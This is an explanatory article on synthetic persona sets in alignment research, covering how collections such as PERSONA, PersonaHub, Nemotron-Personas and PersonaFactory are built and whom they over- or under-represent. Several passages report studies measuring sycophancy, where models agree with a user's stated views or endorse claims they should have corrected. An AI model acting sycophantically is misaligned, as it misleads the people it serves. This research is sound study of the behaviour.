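# Synthetic persona sets in alignment research: whom they represent and how varied they are

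## What is a synthetic persona set?

A synthetic persona is a short profile of a real or invented person that researchers include in the input to a language model (a program that generates text, such as the one behind ChatGPT). The profile may give an age and occupation, a biography, or a few likes and dislikes. A persona set is a collection of such profiles that stands for a population of users. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, use persona sets because people want different things and recruiting thousands of real people for every experiment is slow and expensive.

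*PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) prints one of its profiles in full, that of a 73-year-old woman who was born in the Philippines and is now a US citizen. She is married, retired from a managerial job, and has an income of $178,900. She is a liberal, a Democrat and a Christian. She gardens, talks with her hands, and scores extremely high on openness and extraversion but low on agreeableness. She is one of 1,586 personas that together mirror the US population.

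A researcher can use this woman's profile in two ways. Suppose the question is whether a city should turn a car park into a community garden. The researcher can tell the model to be her and ask for her opinion, or tell the model that she is the user and have it answer her. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls the first role-playing, where the persona belongs to the model, and the second personalization, where it belongs to the user. In role-playing, a good answer is the one she would give, and persona fidelity is how well a model's responses follow the traits in the profile. In personalization, a good answer is one that serves her, which might mean telling her that the garden will cost more than she thinks, and a model that agrees with her anyway is sycophantic.

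Presenting a persona as the user rather than as a role for the model doesn't reliably change the model's answers. In *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024) gave six commercial models the statements from a German voting-advice quiz, along with profiles of leading politicians. One prompt began "I am" and the politician's name, which made the politician the user, and the other began "You are", which made the model play the politician. The answers moved toward the politician's party in much the same way under both prompts, although the team had expected the models to keep more of their default leanings under "I am". These models are old by now, but the problem is general. If both prompts produce the same answers, experimenters can't tell from the answers alone whether a model was adapting to a user or playing a role.

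### Five ways to write a persona

*Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker et al., 2025) reviews 63 papers that use personas and sorts the profiles into five formats.

| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| "I am" | "I am a woman. I have 2 kids." |
| "You are" | "You are a person from New York City" |
| Stated preferences | "I love to go to Disney World every year" |
| Real conversations | Chat logs whose topics and style imply the user's traits |
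| Survey rows | "Age 73, [...] Filipino, Openness: Extremely High" |

The survey row in the table describes the retired gardener mentioned earlier, though the label only partly fits her. Some of her attributes come from US Census Bureau records, but Castricato and colleagues drew her personality scores at random from published probabilities and had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, fill in the open-ended parts.

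The formats also overlap, because some are defined by grammar and others by where the data came from. For example, a first-person biography that a researcher writes from someone's survey answers fits both the "I am" and survey-row formats. Batzner and colleagues rate "real conversations" as the most lifelike format at first sight, but most studies that use it rely on modified versions of PersonaChat, a 2018 dataset in which paid workers chatted while pretending to have the traits on a card.

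### What alignment researchers use them for

One use of a persona set is to produce preference labels for training. Developers commonly train an assistant on pairs of answers, each labelled with the answer a person prefers, and a persona can stand in for that person. Castricato and colleagues had GPT-4 answer a question without seeing the persona's profile, then rewrite the answer to suit the profile. The dataset records the persona as preferring the rewrite. When GPT-4 then played the persona and chose between the two answers, it picked the rewrite 96% of the time, but this is weaker support for the labels than it would be if GPT-4 hadn't also written the answers. The dataset contains 317,200 labelled pairs, and none of the labels comes from a human's choice.

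In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) stay closer to real people by starting from the survey answers of 2,000 respondents in 20 countries. They had models turn each person's answers into everyday dilemmas with a preferred and a dispreferred reply, about 500,000 examples in all. With either approach, a simulator may predict some people better than others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out that these differences can leave some people's preferences poorly represented in training, and work out how to divide a limited budget of human labels among people.

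Tests of sycophancy also use personas. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues released the classic test sets, made up of short user biographies, each followed by a multiple-choice question about politics, philosophy or research on language technology. The score is how often the model picks the answer that matches the user's stated view. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) still uses these tests, sampling 300 items from each of the three topics. Its political sample has 141 conservative and 159 liberal profiles.

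Agreeing with a user isn't always a fault, especially on a philosophical question where experts disagree. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore count only inappropriate agreement, where the model endorses something it should have corrected or challenged. They wrote 3,298 messages for 953 synthetic personas and tested 14 models. Putting the matching profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A conversation from a different persona also raised it, so at least part of the effect doesn't depend on the match.

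Personalization tests measure whether a model can use information about a person. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such test, the PersonaMem benchmark. In one example, a user says early on that they like pizza and, in a later session, that they are trying gluten-free food after discovering a gluten allergy. When the user asks for a food recommendation, the model has to choose among four replies. The correct reply is the one that fits the user's life history, which GPT-4o generated, and the others are outdated or irrelevant. No real user judges the replies, though three annotators checked a sample of 90 and approved nearly all of them. The benchmark has about 6,000 questions based on 20 personas. Its successor, *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), has more than 1,000 personas.

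Political scientists introduced simulated survey respondents, or "silicon samples". In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) wrote a first-person backstory for each of their participants from large US surveys ("Politically, I am a strong Republican") and had GPT-3 continue the text. In one study, GPT-3 continued with four words describing Democrats or Republicans. Human judges thought a person had written 61.7% of the real participants' lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. The "I am" in these backstories is role-play, since the model speaks as the participant.

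Personas can also add variety to training prompts. Synthetic chats tend to sound as if the same wordy, well-punctuated user had typed them all. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built 743,010 personas with typing habits (capitals, typos, emoji, switching between languages) and used them to rewrite user messages in 85 languages. They instructed the rewriting model to keep the request and change only the voice.

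### Who is in the set, and how the model plays them

Argyle and colleagues wrote down a formula that is useful well beyond elections. Let B be a backstory and V a vote. Then the share of votes in the simulated population is

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backstories B.

P(B) is the mix of people in the set, and P(V | B) is how the model votes when given a particular backstory. By default, a model's P(B) reflects the people who write on the internet, so Argyle and colleagues replaced it with the mix from a nationally representative survey. This corrects P(B) but doesn't change P(V | B), so the model can still portray people inaccurately even when the set contains the right people.

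Representativeness, which concerns P(B), is how closely the distribution of traits in a persona set matches that of a named target population. The term is meaningless without a named target, because a set that matches the US census perfectly is still a poor sample of diabetes patients or Reddit users. The task determines which traits need to match. For example, typing habits matter a great deal for training prompts but hardly at all for a simulated vote. Most of the papers that Batzner and colleagues reviewed don't discuss representativeness in the main text.

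A persona set can also match a population on each attribute separately but not on combinations of attributes. The marginal distribution of an attribute is its distribution taken alone, such as the share of women. The joint distribution covers combinations, such as the share of women within each occupation. For example, a population of 100 workers might have 50 nurses, 45 of them women, and 50 engineers, 5 of them women. A persona set with 25 women and 25 men in each job would match both marginals exactly, and so would a set in which every nurse is a woman and every engineer is a man. Both sets would get the joint distribution wrong, because the first has too few female nurses and the second has too many.

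Most published census totals are marginals, which count each attribute separately, so Castricato and colleagues used the Census Bureau's anonymized records of individual people. Doan and colleagues deliberately removed the link between country and occupation because their models kept producing Swiss watchmakers. That seems sensible for generating varied prompts, but it would be a mistake in a simulated survey of Swiss workers.

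Homogeneity means that the personas or their responses vary too little compared with real people. It is independent of representativeness. A set of a thousand very different retirees is varied but doesn't represent the whole country, and a set that matches census proportions exactly can still produce nearly identical answers.

Ecological validity is how closely an experiment resembles the real setting its results are meant to apply to. Batzner and colleagues give the example of a prompt that begins "Suppose there is a person who is politically liberal". Users rarely introduce themselves to a chatbot like that, so even if the set has the right number of liberals, the experiment may be weak evidence of how the chatbot treats liberals in practice.

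### Why overall spread can look right when the people are wrong

Comparing the variance of a set of answers with that of real people's answers can fail badly as a check on variety. A small invented example shows how.

Two groups of equal size answer a question on a 5-point scale. Among real people, one group averages 3.2 and the other 2.8, with a standard deviation of 1.0 inside each group. The total variance is the within-group variance, 1.0² = 1.00, plus the between-group variance. The between-group variance is the squared distance of each group's mean from the overall mean of 3.0, which is 0.2² = 0.04. Group membership therefore explains 0.04 of 1.04, or about 4% of the variance, so knowing someone's group barely helps predict their answer.

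Among the personas, the group means are 4 and 2, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each group. The between-group variance is now 1.0² = 1.00 and the within-group variance is 0.3² = 0.09, so group membership explains 1.00 of 1.09, or about 92% of the total variance. If answers are whole numbers, a within-group variance that small means at least 91 of every 100 personas in the higher group answer exactly 4.

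| | Group means | SD inside groups | Between-group variance | Within-group variance | Total variance | Share explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 3.2 and 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Personas | 4 and 2 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.09 | 92% |
| Flattening only | 3.2 and 2.8 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 31% |
| Exaggeration only | 4 and 2 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |

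The overall mean is 3.0 in both populations, and the total variances, 1.04 and 1.09, are nearly equal, so the personas would pass a check of average and spread. But within-group flattening has made members of the same group more alike than real members are, and between-group exaggeration has pushed the groups further apart. The bottom two rows of the table show each fault alone. Flattening lowers the total variance from 1.04 to 0.13, and exaggeration raises it to 2.00. When both faults are present, these effects nearly cancel.

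Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the profile of one European Social Survey participant, and compared language models' answers to 15 attitude questions with the participants' own. The profiles explain 19% of the variance in the human answers, about 70% in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and 73% in GPT-5-mini's.

They also report how much variance the profile explains when total human variance is set to 1. The figure is 0.62 for Gemini and 0.47 for GPT-5-mini. Dividing each figure by the share of that model's own variance that the profile explains gives a total variance of roughly 0.89 for Gemini and 0.64 for GPT-5-mini. These totals are rough estimates because the published numbers summarize 15 questions. Gemini's overall spread looks nearly human, but its variance among respondents with the same profile is about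 0.27, compared with 0.81 for people.

The share of variance that a trait explains is a much better warning sign than total variance, but it doesn't identify the fault, because exaggerated differences between groups and reduced variation within them both raise it. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views explain about 10% of the real variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles and 60–69% of the variation in models' answers. It concludes that models do not flatten groups, meaning that they don't erase the differences between groups. Models could still understate the variation within each group, and a share of 60–69% could come from either fault or both. Telling them apart requires measuring the variance between groups and the variance within them separately.

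There is no single correct share of the variation in personas' answers that their profiles should explain. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how much of the variation in real people's answers is explained by their recorded traits and attitudes. The figure never exceeded about 11% across ten datasets in which people judged texts for things like toxicity, politeness or irony, but it was 72% for the 2012 US presidential vote. A close match between profile and answer may therefore be quite realistic for votes, but it almost certainly isn't for politeness ratings.

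## How are the main persona collections built?

Persona builders can sample a trait from data about real people, pick it from a hand-written list, or have a language model write it. Researchers can check sampled traits against the source data. Model-written traits reflect associations the model learned in training, and researchers have to count them to find out how common each one is in the set. Most collections mix these methods within a single profile.

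### PersonaChat and Synthetic-Persona-Chat

Paid workers wrote all of PersonaChat, a 2018 dataset of conversations in character. One group invented 1,155 characters, describing each in at least five short first-person sentences about things like pets, jobs and hobbies. Because they made up characters rather than describing themselves, the mix of traits reflects what came to mind when they were asked for a character.

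Synthetic-Persona-Chat is a machine-generated successor to PersonaChat. According to the *Dataset Card for SPC*, it was meant to help chatbots form a deeper connection with their users. With PersonaChat as a seed, one language model wrote new conversations and other models picked the best, which were then used to improve the next round. The result is about 20,000 conversations, some between PersonaChat's own characters and some between new characters that a model wrote. No step uses data about a population, so if the 2018 workers rarely thought of, say, night-shift cleaners, the process would not correct for that.

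### PersonaHub

PersonaHub is far bigger and has a different purpose, which is to make synthetic data more varied. A model asked repeatedly for a maths problem tends to return similar ones. In *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) get around this by adding a persona to each request. The model writes about how far a truck can go on a tank of fuel when the persona is a moving-company driver, and about reaction rates when it is a chemist.

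Ge and colleagues started from RedPajama v2, a public collection of web text, and asked a language model who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike each text. A guideline on injections for children produced the persona of a pediatric nurse, and a poll about mobile games that of a gaming enthusiast. The team asked for descriptions as specific as possible, and detailed texts produced detailed personas. For example, a passage on a supposed room-temperature superconductor produced a physicist who specializes in superconductivity and would want to follow news of that material.

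This method misses people who are hard to find on the web, such as children and beggars. Ge and colleagues therefore gave the model each persona and asked who had a close relationship with that person. The nurse led to a child with a chronic illness, and a shelter worker would lead to a beggar. They repeated this for six rounds, a number based on the idea that six steps of acquaintance connect any two people.

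By then they had billions of personas, many of them nearly the same, and they removed duplicates in two passes. The first pass compared the words in the descriptions with MinHash, a fast approximate method, and dropped personas with a similarity above 0.9 to another. The second applied the same threshold to the descriptions' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. After some simple quality filters, 1,015,863,523 personas remained.

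A language model wrote every trait in PersonaHub, and none were sampled from data about people. Survey researchers draw their sample from a list called a sampling frame, such as an electoral roll. PersonaHub's sampling frame is web text, so the number of nurses in the raw collection depends on how much text would interest a nurse, not on how many nurses there are. One real person can also turn into several personas. A nurse who plays mobile games and is brushing up on linear algebra might read text on all three subjects, and the method would produce a nurse, a gamer and a maths enthusiast.

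The relationship step adds children but doesn't fix this, because their number depends on how many existing personas have a child in their lives and on how often the model generates that child first. In Ge and colleagues' example, the nurse led to a colleague and a medical supplier as well as a child.

When a survey has the wrong mix of people, researchers usually reweight the responses, which requires knowing each respondent's demographic traits. PersonaHub descriptions are usually one or two sentences long, and many give no age, sex or country. Researchers would have to invent the missing traits before they could reweight the set to match a census.

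Ge and colleagues note that a billion personas is about 13% of the world's population, but this compares only the sizes. Their description of the personas as "distributed carriers of world knowledge" is more accurate, because the collection works a bit like an index of the topics people write about. This makes it useful for generating varied maths problems. Not all the personas are people. *Personas with Attitudes* (2024), which used PersonaHub personas to label data, reports one that described a Brazilian spider.

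Researchers who say they used PersonaHub have rarely used all of it. The first release contained 200,000 personas. In February 2025 the team added 370 million "expert" personas, meaning people with extraordinary skills, which presumably made the public part even less like the general population. According to the notice in Tencent AI Lab's *Persona Hub* (2024), the project's code repository, GPT-4, Llama-3 and Qwen generated the data. The notice limits the data to research and requires users to follow those models' licences.

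### The PERSONA population

Castricato and colleagues built their 1,586 personas from real people's census data. They sampled fields such as age, sex, race, education, occupation, income and place of birth from the Census Bureau's anonymized American Community Survey records. A program assembled the fields into profiles, and GPT-4 checked each one for inconsistencies, such as someone under 18 earning hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. GPT-4 rejected about 8.5% of the profiles, and the program drew replacements.

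This check is a bit odd, because real people can't be inconsistent and a complete census record should therefore never fail it. It's unclear from the paper whether the program combined fields from different people or GPT-4 rejected real people who merely looked strange. A real record can easily look wrong. For example, the profile of the retired gardener from the previous section lists related children aged 5 to 17 in the family, but also a householder with no children under 18. Both can be true, because census categories count grandchildren as related children but not as the householder's own.

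Rejecting profiles also changes the mix of people. If a group makes up a share p of the original draws, GPT-4 rejects a fraction r of that group, and it rejects a fraction R of all draws, then the group's final share is

p × (1 − r) / (1 − R).

Suppose a group with unusual households makes up 5% of draws and GPT-4 rejects 30% of its profiles. With an overall rejection rate (R) of 8.5%, the group's final share is 0.05 × 0.70 / 0.915, or about 3.8%. The true rejection rates by group are unknown. Castricato and colleagues show that their final set closely follows the census on individual attributes, but the filter judges combinations of attributes, so it could mostly distort how often particular combinations appear.

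The other traits come from outside the census. Scores for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) are the random draws mentioned earlier, and core values, quirks and mannerisms come from a list the team compiled by hand. GPT-4 wrote the open-ended parts from the profile and a selection of categories such as "lifestyle". The team had tried to generate these parts with a program too, but found it hard to make them fit the rest of the person.

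The full list has 33 attributes. Religion, ideology and party must be added in a later step, because the American Community Survey doesn't ask about them. In one published profile, of a ten-year-old girl in California, the age, race and birthplace are survey fields. Her ideology is "Believes in fairness and kindness" and her political views are "Too young to have political views", which read as if a language model wrote them. These least grounded attributes may matter most for alignment research, because they probably drive a persona's judgment when it rates answers to a controversial question.

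The paper's conclusion splits the set into 1,000 training and 568 test personas, for a total of 1,568. The correct total is almost certainly 1,586, because each persona has 200 preference pairs and 1,586 × 200 gives the dataset's stated total of 317,200. The benchmark code is available under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use.

### Nemotron-Personas

The chip company NVIDIA publishes Nemotron-Personas, a family of national persona sets that it also uses to train its own Nemotron models. For example, personas play the users in simulated conversations with tool-using agents, and the people making requests in training data that teaches models to refuse harmful ones. NVIDIA's developer note *Designing Nemotron-Personas* divides the pipeline into four stages. Two stages sample traits, and the other two use a model to write them.

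The first stage draws a score for each of the Big Five traits, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A table then converts each score into a label, from "very low" to "very high", and a fixed descriptive sentence. The sentence for very low openness is "Strongly prefers routine and the familiar." The later stages work from these sentences because a language model can use them more effectively than a number.

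The second stage draws the demographic traits. Drawing each one separately would produce absurd people, and NVIDIA's example is a three-year-old surgeon who has been married for 30 years. The pipeline instead uses a probabilistic graphical model, which is a network of variables in which each one depends directly on only a few others. A small made-up network might be

P(age, sex, education, job) = P(age) × P(sex) × P(education | age, sex) × P(job | education, sex).

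The program generates a person by drawing an age and a sex, then an education level plausible for that age and sex, then a job plausible for that education and sex. It never produces a three-year-old surgeon, for example, because the network doesn't assign medical degrees at that age.

The network needs far less data than a full table of every combination of traits. A table with 100 ages, two sexes, ten education levels and 560 occupations would have 1.12 million cells, and splitting it by the roughly 29,000 postal areas in the US set would make it over 32 billion. No government publishes such a table. But wherever the network has no link between two traits, it assumes that neither directly affects the other. In the made-up network, age affects a person's job only through education, so a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old of the same sex with the same degree are equally likely to be a chief executive.

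*NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati et al., 2026) describes the US model as encoding "selected joint distributions" from Census Bureau tables, along with data on how common names are. The Korean set's documentation, quoted in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (Bae, 2026), is more specific about what is missing. It states that sex, income, education and field of study each influence occupation independently, without interactions. Such a model can learn that women are less likely to be engineers and that engineering graduates are more likely to be, but not that the gap between men and women might be much smaller among engineering graduates than among everyone else. The audits discussed later address whether such gaps show up in the finished personas.

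Sampling demographic traits before writing personas still seems to work much better than leaving everything to a language model. Greco and colleagues report that a version of the US set made with only a language model failed to reproduce even the distribution of ages, let alone how education varies with place and sex. This is NVIDIA's own comparison, but the opposite result would be surprising.

In the third stage, a language model uses the name, demographic traits and personality sentences to write the person's cultural background, skills, career goals and hobbies. In the fourth, a model turns all of this into nine descriptions, including a short summary, a longer portrait, and professional, financial, medical and culinary descriptions. Its instructions require it to convey cultural heritage through practices and traditions without naming it.

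The health conditions in the medical description don't come from official statistics. The prompt calls for "very specific health conditions", but the published version gives the model no health data, only details such as age, background, hobbies and personality, so the model chooses which personas have a condition such as diabetes. Someone who used the US personas to test a medical chatbot would therefore have a realistic spread of ages and postal areas, but not necessarily of illnesses.

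The editions use different models to generate personas. NVIDIA (2025) reports using GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, for the US set and permits its commercial use. Bae reports that Google's Gemma 4 generated the Korean set, which is under the CC BY 4.0 licence. This licence allows almost any use with attribution.

By August 2026 the collection covered ten regions: the United States, Japan, India, Singapore, Brazil, France, South Korea, El Salvador, Vietnam and Belgium. Greco and colleagues count 15 editions, because India has one in English and two in Hindi, each in a different script, and Belgium has editions in four languages.

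NVIDIA's advertised persona counts can exceed the number of different people in a set. *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) gives the size of the US set as 6 million personas, but NVIDIA's collection page, *Nemotron-Personas*, shows only 1 million rows for it. Each row describes one invented person, and NVIDIA counts the different descriptions of that person as separate personas. A study that samples from the US set can therefore include at most 1 million different people. The Korean set also has 1 million rows, with seven descriptions in each, and a stated size of 7 million. The Belgian set instead has more rows than personas, with 1.2 million rows for 300,000 personas, presumably because each person appears in all four languages.

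### PersonaFactory

Doan and colleagues built PersonaFactory's 743,010 profiles to change how user messages sound, so each profile has a background layer and a separate style layer. They began with a hand-made grid of 177 countries, 599 sub-regions and 575 occupations. For each profile, a program sets the country and sub-region, occupation, gender, age, comfort with technology, and attitude to AI (pragmatic, skeptical, enthusiastic or naive). These values follow the team's quotas rather than population statistics. For example, each attitude to AI gets about a quarter of the profiles, and Indonesia has slightly more profiles than China or India.

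One of three open models (Gemma 4, Ministral 3 or GLM-4.7-Flash) then writes the rest in a single pass. For the background layer, this includes education, language, hobbies and a short biography. The style layer covers capital letters, punctuation, emoji, abbreviations, typos, message length and greetings, plus a few personal quirks and a sample message.

Much of the prompt, which Doan and colleagues publish in full, is meant to prevent clichés. It forbids the model from swapping the assigned job for whatever the region is famous for. It also bans floppy disks and Soviet nostalgia for anyone too young to remember them. A quirk that would fit most people of the same region, gender or education counts as a stereotype, and the model has to find something more personal. This probably makes the profiles more distinctive, but it could also make them less typical, because most people share their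 typing habits with many others.

A fourth model, MiniMax-M2.5, then acted as a judge, scoring each profile for coherence, plausibility, realism and stereotypes. Before the final scoring, a repair step corrected errors such as a software developer with implausibly poor computer skills. The judge rejected about 4.5% of the 795,743 candidates, and a further filter removed 17,092 profiles that were near-duplicates or came from an overfull part of the grid. The judge flagged only 0.2% of profiles for more than trivial stereotyping. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the judge is itself a language model and may not detect stereotypes it shares with the models that wrote the profiles.

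The style layer does seem to change how models write. In one experiment, Doan and colleagues rewrote 800 user messages using the same personas described in different formats. With a 13-word description in the manner of PersonaHub, the judge found that only 5.5% of the rewrites had taken on the persona's style, barely more than the 3.1% without any persona. With the full PersonaFactory profile of about 280 words, the figure was 69.2%, although the share of rewrites that kept the original request fell from 99.8% to 96.1%. This shows that models follow the stated style, but not that people like the persona type that way. The writer models derived the typing habits from age, education, native language and comfort with technology, without any data on real typing. Doan and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim the profiles show how any real group communicates.

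To stop the models from producing Swiss watchmakers, the team drew occupations independently of country. This means that

P(country, occupation) = P(country) × P(occupation),

so every country gets roughly the same mix of jobs. Suppose farmers are 2% of workers in one country and 40% in another, and 8% of the persona bank. Both countries then end up with about 8% farmers, which is four times too many in the first and a fifth of the right number in the second.

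Doan and colleagues also wanted to remove the models' tendency to create too many farm workers in Eastern Europe and Asia. The models were probably exaggerating a real difference, since farming employs a much larger share of workers in many Asian countries than in Switzerland. Independent sampling removes both the exaggeration and the real difference. It also reduces differences between countries in other traits. The program matches comfort with technology to a persona's sector of work, so if every country has the same mix of sectors, each also has about the same level of comfort with technology, which partly determines typing style.

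Drawing each country's jobs from its own labour statistics would avoid the Swiss watchmakers and keep the real differences between countries. But it would require comparable job tables for 177 countries, which is a lot of work for a bank meant mainly to make prompts sound less alike. However, the licence wouldn't stop someone from later treating the bank's Vietnamese profiles as a sample of Vietnam's population. Doan and colleagues call the licence permissive and rule out only profiling, targeting and passing off synthetic text as a real person's words.

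### Distinct descriptions and real populations

| Collection | Size | What determines the mix of people | What a model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat | 1,155 characters | Workers' imagination | Nothing |
| Synthetic-Persona-Chat | About 20,000 conversations | PersonaChat, then a model | Conversations and some characters |
| PersonaHub | About 1 billion personas, partly released | Web text | Everything |
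| PERSONA | 1,586 personas | US census records, after a GPT-4 filter | Open-ended traits |
| Nemotron-Personas | About 9.6 million rows in ten regions | A network fitted to official statistics | Background, skills, goals, hobbies and all descriptions |
| PersonaFactory | 743,010 profiles | The team's grid and quotas | Education, biography and typing style |

*MatrAIx* (2026) introduces a collection of 8.3 billion records, about one for every person alive, each with up to 1,290 attributes. It samples many of the records from distributions based on outside sources, with rules about which traits go together. Any resemblance to the world's population would come from these distributions and not from the number of records, though size alone can make a set look representative.

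De-duplication can give the same false comfort, because it guarantees that the personas in a set differ, while many people in a real population would look like duplicates. Suppose a model's raw output includes 300 supermarket cashiers, described in almost the same words, and one restorer of harpsichords. A filter like PersonaHub's could leave one of each. The raw output may not have had the right number of cashiers, but the filter would discard whatever information it did have about how common they are. Lowering the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.5, as Ge and colleagues suggest when variety matters more than size, would make this worse by merging cashiers with other shop workers while leaving the harpsichord restorer untouched.

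The filter also compares only the descriptions, so it may keep both a nurse who gives injections and a nurse who runs a blood-pressure clinic, even if they would answer nearly every survey question the same way. A sample that matched a real country's population would have to keep both nurses and all the cashiers it drew, however repetitive their descriptions were.

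## Which people are over-represented, and which are missing?

Most papers that use synthetic personas don't include enough information for readers to work out who the personas are. The best evidence comes from Batzner and colleagues, who searched the proceedings of leading conferences on AI, language technology and human–computer interaction for papers from January 2023 to April 2025 with "persona" in the title or abstract. Two of the team independently screened the results and kept 63 peer-reviewed papers that ran experiments on language models. Four members tested a list of questions on the same few papers and revised it where their answers differed. Two researchers then coded each paper and settled disagreements by discussion.

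### What papers report about their personas

Of the 63 papers, 27 (43%) target an undifferentiated "general population". Another 25% target users of a particular platform, such as members of a Reddit community, and 11% target fictional characters. Only 8% name a geographic group, 8% an occupation and 5% a group of patients.

Only 22 of the 63 papers (35%) explicitly discuss whether their personas are representative. The question hardly applies to the roughly seven papers on fictional characters, but at least 34 of the other 56 don't explicitly discuss it.

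Many researchers also inherit their personas. A third of the papers (21) use an existing dataset such as PersonaChat without changes, and another 10 make only minor modifications. Someone who reuses PersonaChat's invented characters has few demographic traits to report. This may partly explain why about half of the papers (30) name no sociodemographic attribute in their main text. The rest name these:

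| Attribute | Papers that name it | Share of all 63 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 25 | 40% |
| Age | 19 | 30% |
| Race or ethnicity | 17 | 27% |
| Political views | 16 | 25% |
| Education | 14 | 22% |
| Religion | 12 | 19% |
| Non-binary gender | 7 | 11% |
| Economic status | 5 | 8% |
| Language | 5 | 8% |
| Disability | 5 | 8% |
| Sexual orientation | 3 | 5% |
| Veteran status | 1 | 2% |

Batzner and colleagues point out that few persona papers mention disability, sexual orientation or veteran status, although social media platforms' rules on protected groups include all three. The table counts attributes rather than people. A paper that names race could still have personas of only one race, and most of the papers that name gender apparently don't mention non-binary people.

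The team also recorded where the papers' authors work: 34% in the United States, 18% in China, 17% in South Korea, 8% in India, 6% in Singapore and 5% in Japan. None of the papers includes a statement on how its authors' backgrounds might have shaped their choices. This suggests that ideas of an ordinary user held by researchers in the United States and China are likely to go unquestioned, though it doesn't show that the personas themselves are American or Chinese.

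The review has two main limits. Batzner and colleagues coded how papers describe their personas, not the personas themselves, because they couldn't compare the datasets directly, since many repositories contained only sample prompts or incomplete scripts. They also searched for only one word, at a limited set of conferences. The review would miss a paper that calls its personas "simulated users" or "silicon samples", and it excludes preprints, workshop papers and journals, including the political science journal that published Argyle and colleagues' simulated voters.

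In *Using AI for User Representation*, Salminen, Amin and Jansen (2025) collected 83 prompts from 27 articles in which researchers had a language model write user personas. Nearly all of the resulting personas included demographic attributes. These articles come from a product design tradition in which personas are expected to have an age and a job, so the lack of demographic information in half of the papers Batzner and colleagues reviewed is probably not typical of every field that uses personas.

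### Older people and manual workers

Doan and colleagues counted who is in their PersonaFactory bank and report that it is younger, better educated and more comfortable with technology than a representative population. Students and people in technology jobs are especially common. The mean age is 39.6, and 48.3% of the profiles have a high level of comfort with technology, compared with 7.9% who have a low one. The split between women (48.9%) and men (49.1%) is nearly even, and 2.0% of the profiles are non-binary people.

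The skews in age, occupation and comfort with technology mostly come from the team's own settings, while the skew in education comes from the model. A less biased model could therefore fix the education skew but not the age skew.

Doan and colleagues don't say which population they are comparing the bank with, which matters because a mean adult age of 39.6 would be low in Japan and high in Niger. Some lean toward younger and more technical people may even be appropriate in a bank that imitates chatbot users.

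*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) shows how to build in a lean like this deliberately. Its personas represent US Twitter users, so it combines each age group's share of the population with the rate at which that group uses the platform:

P(age | Twitter) ∝ P(Twitter | age) × P(age).

Suppose half of all adults are under 50, and 30% of adults under 50 use a platform, compared with 10% of older adults. Three quarters of the platform's users are then under 50, so a persona set that matched the census would have too many older people to represent those users.

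Still, some sets contain so few older people that it's hard to think of a general-purpose target that would justify it. Salminen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Deus Ex Machina and Personas from Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write 450 personas of people addicted to alcohol, opioids, gambling, online shopping or social media. Only one was 65 or over. Eleven were retired, so at least ten had retired before 65.

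Researchers can also exclude older people by accident. *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025) matched the occupations of 310 personas to the census for England and Wales, but this did not make their ages or genders representative. The prompt limited ages to 60 or below, and the researchers did not raise this limit when they added retired personas to match the census. The prompt also left gender unspecified, and GPT-4 wrote 200 male biographies and 102 female ones.

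| Personas | Number | Mean age | Age range |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaFactory | 743,010 | 39.6 | 18–80 |
| Salminen and colleagues | 450 | 37.0 | 17–67 |
| *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* | 310 | 39.1 | 18–60 |

Occupations can be skewed even when they look varied. Salminen and colleagues count 201 different jobs among their 450 personas and regard this as very diverse. But the most common jobs were graphic designer, real estate agent and accountant, with 12 personas each, and graphic designers surely make up far less than 2.7% of real workers. *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) describes ten GPT-4o personas, aged 27 to 50, who all had different jobs, but every job was a white-collar role such as data analyst, HR manager or UX designer. Ten personas are too few to estimate anything precisely, but a random sample of ten workers would rarely leave out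 all drivers, cleaners, cooks and builders.

### Country, race and religion

Neither Salminen and colleagues' prompts nor the personas mentioned a country, so the team used a tool that guesses nationality from names. It assigned 385 of the 450 personas (85.6%) to the United States, 25 to the United Kingdom, 14 to Mexico, and none to India or mainland China. Names are weak evidence of nationality, since many Australians, for example, have names that are also common in the United States. It is safer to conclude that GPT-4 usually gave the personas names that are common in the United States.

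Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, asked for the missing traits directly. They gave five models 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and told them to invent the person behind each set, including their age, race, religion and location. They repeated this ten times per model. The typical persona was about 30, had an educated job and lived in a big American city. (Most were also politically centrist or progressive, a slant that a later section takes up.)

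In four of the five models, between 89% and 100% of the personas were white. In the fifth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 62% were white and 35% were Asian. Less than 1% of each model's personas were Black, and three of the models produced none in 8,260 attempts. None of the five models produced any Muslim or Jewish personas.

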